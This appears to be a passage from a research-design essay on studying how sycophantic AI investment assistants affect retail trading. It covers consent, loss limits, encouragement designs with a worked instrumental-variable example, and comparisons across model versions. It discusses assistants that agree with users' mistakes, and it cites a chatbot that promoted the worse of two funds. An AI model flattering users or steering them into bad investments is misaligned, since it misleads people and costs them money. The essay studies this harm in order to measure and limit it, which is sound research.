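Luck can also distort measures of confidence. Smith School of Business' *The Confidence Trap in DIY Investing* describes a four-week trading game with 194 people. Cory Hinds measured their overconfidence as the balance they predicted minus the balance they ended with. If the market falls unexpectedly, everyone looks overconfident by this measure. Comparing randomly assigned groups over the same weeks removes most of that problem.

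### Consent and loss limits

In the laboratory, an AI that agrees with participants' every mistake can cost each of them a few dollars at most. Researchers could tell them beforehand that the assistants differ in how they respond, and explain afterwards which one they had. Giving the same AI to people investing their savings would be much harder to justify. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot, which promoted the worse of two funds, shows how easily people can be led into a bad investment.

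A field trial should compare the existing assistant with less agreeable versions, so that nobody gets more flattery than they would outside the trial. Such a trial can show whether less agreement helps, but not how much harm a more sycophantic assistant would do.

An advisor that agrees less can also do harm, for instance by frightening someone out of a sensible first investment. The trial could exclude borrowing and options, apply only to orders below a fixed share of a customer's savings, and have an independent committee stop it if one group starts losing much more than another. Limiting stakes is better than promising to refund losses, because customers who keep their gains and get their losses back have more reason to gamble, which would change the behaviour the researchers want to measure.

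A consent form explaining that chatbots flatter people may make participants discount the flattery the study is meant to test. The form could instead say that the assistant's style will vary, that some versions may be less critical than others, and that researchers will link participants' chats to their trades. Chats about money often mention illness, debts or divorce, so researchers could keep only what they need, such as which choice the user was leaning towards and the number of arguments on each side, and delete the text.

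A budgeting app would be a safer place to start. Users could say how sure they are that they will keep to a spending plan, discuss the plan with the assistant, and find out within a month whether they were right. Their losses would usually be small, although people already in debt would still need protection.

### Encouraging people to use an assistant

Where a company won't alter its assistant, researchers could randomly encourage some customers to use it, for example with a free month. Not everyone who gets the offer will accept, and some people will use the assistant without it. The effect of using it is therefore

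(average outcome with encouragement − average outcome without) / (share using it with encouragement − share using it without)

Suppose that 40% of encouraged customers use the assistant, compared with 20% of the others, and that encouraged customers make 2.2 trades a month instead of 2.0. Dividing the difference in trades (0.2) by the difference in the proportion using the assistant (0.2) gives an effect of one extra trade a month. This is the effect on people who used the assistant because of the offer, and it may not apply to those who would have used it anyway or who ignored the offer.

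The calculation assumes that the offer affects trading only by getting people to use the assistant. But the offer may also remind them that they own shares. *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2020) found that a broker's standard push messages about stocks increased investors' risk-taking. The comparison group should therefore get an equally noticeable message about something else, such as a free month of a news service.

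Low take-up could make the study impractical. In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues studied about 8,000 customers of a large German broker who were offered unbiased advice. Only about 5% accepted, and they hardly followed the advice. Those who most needed advice were the least likely to get it. If an offer led just 5% of people to use an assistant, a five-point effect on the users would shrink to a quarter of a point across the whole group. The study would then need 400 times as many people, or about 130,000 per group instead of 320.

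If researchers encourage a random group of people to use an AI assistant, they measure the whole effect of access, which includes the assistant's information and the attention it draws to investing as well as its agreement. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) cites research by Bianchi and Brière in which automated advice made employees pay more attention to their savings plans and trade more. To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers would have to encourage one random group to use an agreeable assistant and another to use a more critical one. They should not encourage people to use a product that they expect to be harmful, and people must be able to refuse without losing any service.

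### Changes of model version

Companies often replace the model behind an assistant, and they may do so for some customers before others. Customers still have access to AI after the change, unlike in an outage. Researchers can compare how behaviour changes among customers who have the new model with how it changes among those still using the old one. If the first group goes from ten trades a month to nine while the second goes from ten to eleven, the new model's estimated effect is two fewer trades a month. Arnold and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for push messages.

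Studying how people's trading changes when an AI advisor switches to a new version estimates the effect of the new version as a whole. A version that agrees less may also give better-informed or shorter answers, and any of these changes could affect trading. Before the switch, researchers could send both versions the same set of good and bad plans and count how often each one agrees. A series of updates, some of which change agreement much more than others, would provide better evidence than a single update.

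The estimate also assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if neither had switched models. That is doubtful if a company gives new models to its most enthusiastic customers first, since they may react differently to a rise in the market. The company could solve this by choosing at random when each customer switches. Researchers should also compare new switchers only with customers still on the old version, because people who switched months ago may still be changing their habits.

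Customers rarely consent to each model update, so researchers should ask them for permission before linking their chats to their trades. If a company finds that its current model approves dangerous plans, it should fix the model for everyone at once, even if that leaves the study without a comparison group.
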